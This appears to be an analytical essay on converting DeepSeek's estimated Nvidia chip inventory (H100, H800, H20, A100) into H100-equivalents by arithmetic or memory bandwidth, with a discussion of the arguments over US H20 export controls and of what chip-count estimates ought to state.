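In January 2025, the chief executive of Scale AI said in a television interview that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. In *DeepSeek Debates*, written for SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) also estimated about 50,000 chips, but they counted all of Nvidia's Hopper generation and warned that this was not the same as 50,000 H100s. They thought DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s, with the rest H20s. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that founded it.

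heise's *DeepSeek*, an article on a German technology site, gives SemiAnalysis' full breakdown, including 30,000 H20s and 10,000 older A100s. It suggests that the claim of 50,000 H100s came from a misunderstanding, since the H100, H800 and H20 are all Hopper chips.

| Chips | Number | H100s by peak arithmetic | H100s by memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| H800 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
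| H20 | 30,000 | 4,490 | 35,820 |
| All Hopper chips | 50,000 | 24,490 | 55,820 |
| A100 | 10,000 | 3,150 | 5,970 |
| Everything | 60,000 | 27,640 | 61,790 |

The claim of 50,000 H100s was about twice the fleet's total measured by peak arithmetic and slightly below its total measured by memory bandwidth, though the near match with bandwidth was a coincidence. The Hopper chips would count as roughly 22,500 to 28,000 H100s for training and about 29,000 for serving DeepSeek-R1 in large batches. These are DeepSeek's main kinds of work, and both totals are much closer to the arithmetic figure.

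The number of H20s is the least certain part. Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had orders for many more, so some of the 30,000 may not have arrived by then. The breakdown fits SemiAnalysis' estimate that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion. At roughly $34,000 per chip for H100 and H800 servers, $18,750 for H20s and $25,000 for A100s, the 60,000 chips would cost $1.5 billion. But the analysts probably calculated the cost from the same inventory, so the match only shows that their numbers are consistent with each other.

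DeepSeek-V3's training run used 2,048 H800s, which works out to about 8% of the company's Hopper capacity. An estimate of the chips DeepSeek needed for that run is therefore much smaller than an estimate of the chips it owned, even before any conversion to H100-equivalents.

### The argument that an H20 is worth an H100

Some analysts conclude that an H20 is worth at least as much as an H100. They argue that inference now drives AI capability, that decode dominates inference, and that decode depends on memory bandwidth, which the H20 has more of.

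**Inference drives capability.** In Somala's account, reasoning models give better answers when they generate more text, and developers can train the next model on the best of that text. Agents and automated research need even more inference. IFP cites analysts who expected inference to use 4.5 times as much computing power as training by 2026.

But these figures show where computing power goes, not what makes models better. A company could use most of its chips to answer customers' questions without improving its model. Inference also requires a trained model. Patel and colleagues think DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, benefited immensely from DeepSeek-V3, the base model DeepSeek trained on H800s.

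Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers use and what shares go to research, training and inference. Estimates like these can replace guesses about those shares, but they can't measure how much each use contributes to capability.

Coding agents' work is mostly prefill unless nearly all the input comes from the cache, so the claim that decode dominates inference doesn't fit them. It was a reasonable description of chatbots that wrote long answers to short questions.

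Huawei seems to expect plenty of demand for both prefill and decode. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's Ascend 950 comes in two versions with the same computing die. The version for prefill reads its memory at 1.6 terabytes per second, and the other reads at 4. The two should count the same by arithmetic speed, but by memory bandwidth the faster version counts as 2.5 of the slower one, so future totals for Chinese chips will depend on the measure used, as totals for H20s already do.

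**Decode depends on bandwidth.** Somala writes that chips typically use only about 10% of their peak arithmetic in decode, compared with 30% to 50% in training. This is weaker support for the argument than it seems, because an H20 has 15% of an H100's peak and would need to run at 67% of its own peak to match an H100 running at 10%. Ant Group's H20s reached about 52% in prefill, where high utilization is normally easier to achieve.

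The premise holds for small batches and for some models with long conversations, but not for DeepSeek-R1 in large batches. This exception covers a lot of the H20's use, since DeepSeek's models were a main reason for the surge in H20 orders.

### The argument that an H20 is worth a sixth of an H100

The opposing view is that frontier training determines how capable a country's models are, and that this training depends on arithmetic performance. On that view, an H20 counts as 0.15 of an H100. Leicht argues in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* that a country able to import only H20s would lack the hardware to build a competitive frontier model.

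Reinforcement learning complicates the premise that frontier training decides capability, because much of its computing power goes to generating text. Patel and colleagues note that DeepSeek didn't disclose how much computing power R1 took, but they think its reinforcement learning and synthetic data required a considerable amount.

The table shows the H100-equivalent value of an H20 in a training project that includes text generation. It uses the formula for mixed work, with a rate of 0.2 for updating the weights and either 0.3 or 1.2 for generating text.

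| Share of H100 time spent generating text | H20's rate if generation counts as 0.3 | H20's rate if generation counts as 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| 80% | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.29 | 0.80 |

The lower rate for generation is usually more realistic. Nobody is waiting for the answers in reinforcement learning, so a company can use batches as large as memory allows, and large batches favour the H100. But long chains of reasoning fill the memory and keep batches smaller, which helps the H20, especially with grouped-query attention.

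H20s can also add to training capacity indirectly, by taking over inference and freeing stronger chips for training. Leicht describes this as a "total compute" view. If DeepSeek used all 30,000 of its H20s to serve R1, they would do the work of about 9,000 H100s or H800s. Without them, the same service would occupy almost half of DeepSeek's 20,000 stronger chips. Each H20 would therefore add 0.3 of an H100 to training capacity, twice its value when converted by peak arithmetic. The benefit ends once no stronger chips are left on inference.

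The premise that training depends on arithmetic holds up better, since the H20's higher utilisation raises its conversion rate only to about 0.2 H100-equivalents. IFP calculated that training Tencent's Hunyuan-Large on fewer than 2,700 H20s would have taken four to nine months. Training on H20s is possible, but a company racing its competitors would need many more.

Both arguments apply the formula for mixed work as if one activity took up all the time, bandwidth-limited decode in one case and training in the other. Real companies do both, along with prefill. Unless stronger chips handle the training and prefill, an H20's conversion rate is normally much closer to 0.2 or 0.3 H100-equivalents than to 1.

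### Positions on exports

A conversion rate doesn't settle whether the United States should export the H20. IFP emphasised the chip's speed at inference and wanted to stop the shipments. McGuire compares chips by arithmetic performance, where the H20 is weak, but he also opposes looser controls. Leicht calls the H20 a top-tier inference chip and still sets out a case for exporting it.

That case starts from the purpose of the 2022 controls, which Leicht says was to limit China's frontier AI, not its economy. Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, said in Beijing in 2024 that the United States was not focused on "containing or holding back China". China's plans rely on using AI throughout its economy, which takes a lot of inference. If Washington blocked inference chips, Chinese leaders might conclude that it was now targeting their economic growth, and they could respond with sabotage,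 tighter limits on rare materials or a faster timetable for Taiwan. Because the United States is already ahead, it has good reason to avoid such shocks.

Leicht adds that Chinese companies that keep using Nvidia chips will be slower to build software around Huawei's. He expects Chinese factories to meet the country's demand for inference eventually, so he thinks exports would matter for only a few years.

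He is not sure the case succeeds. His main objection is that every imported H20 could free a comparable Huawei chip for export, which would help China compete with American suppliers in other countries. He also considers a compromise in which Chinese companies rent H20s abroad, but doubts Beijing would want to depend on computers that another government could switch off.

Somala's main argument for a ban is that every H20 sold before it would keep its value for years, because chips limited by memory remain useful for inference longer than for training. IFP proposed adding memory bandwidth to the export thresholds, or restricting any data-centre chip packaged with memory that the rules already control when sold separately. Either change would have covered the H20.

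Nvidia has argued for access to the Chinese market throughout. Blablová and Rahman report that Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, lobbied President Trump in person in 2025, warning that Nvidia would lose $5.5 billion and saying the United States needed exports to keep its lead in AI. In April 2026 he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia has a financial interest in selling to China, but the argument about Chinese software doesn't depend on that interest.

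US officials stopped H20 exports in April 2025 but allowed the stronger H200 by the end of that year. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Kessler, the Commerce Department official, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. Nvidia itself halted Hopper shipments in November 2026, shortly after Huang resigned. On the day it announced the halt, the company also set up a board committee to oversee export controls and national security policy.

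### What an estimate has to state

To make a total comparable with others, an analyst should first give the number of each type of chip and the date of the count, so that readers can redo the conversion by any measure. The analyst should also say whether the count covers chips sold, delivered, installed or on order, and whether it includes smuggled chips and chips rented abroad.

To define a total based on peak arithmetic, an analyst need only state the number format, the version of the H100 and that the peaks are dense. A total based on real work needs more detail: the model, the split between training, prefill and decode, the length of the conversations and the speed each user receives. The uncertainty in the chip count should have its own interval, separate from the range produced by different conversion rates. If an analyst merges the two, a reader can't tell whether better sales data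 would narrow the result.

For DeepSeek, one sentence could give most of this information: "In January 2025, DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to an estimated 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, some possibly still on order, equal to about 24,500 H100 SXM chips by dense 8-bit arithmetic." Readers could also use those counts to calculate the total of 55,800 by memory bandwidth, which they couldn't do from "50,000 Hopper chips" because it doesn't give the number of each model.
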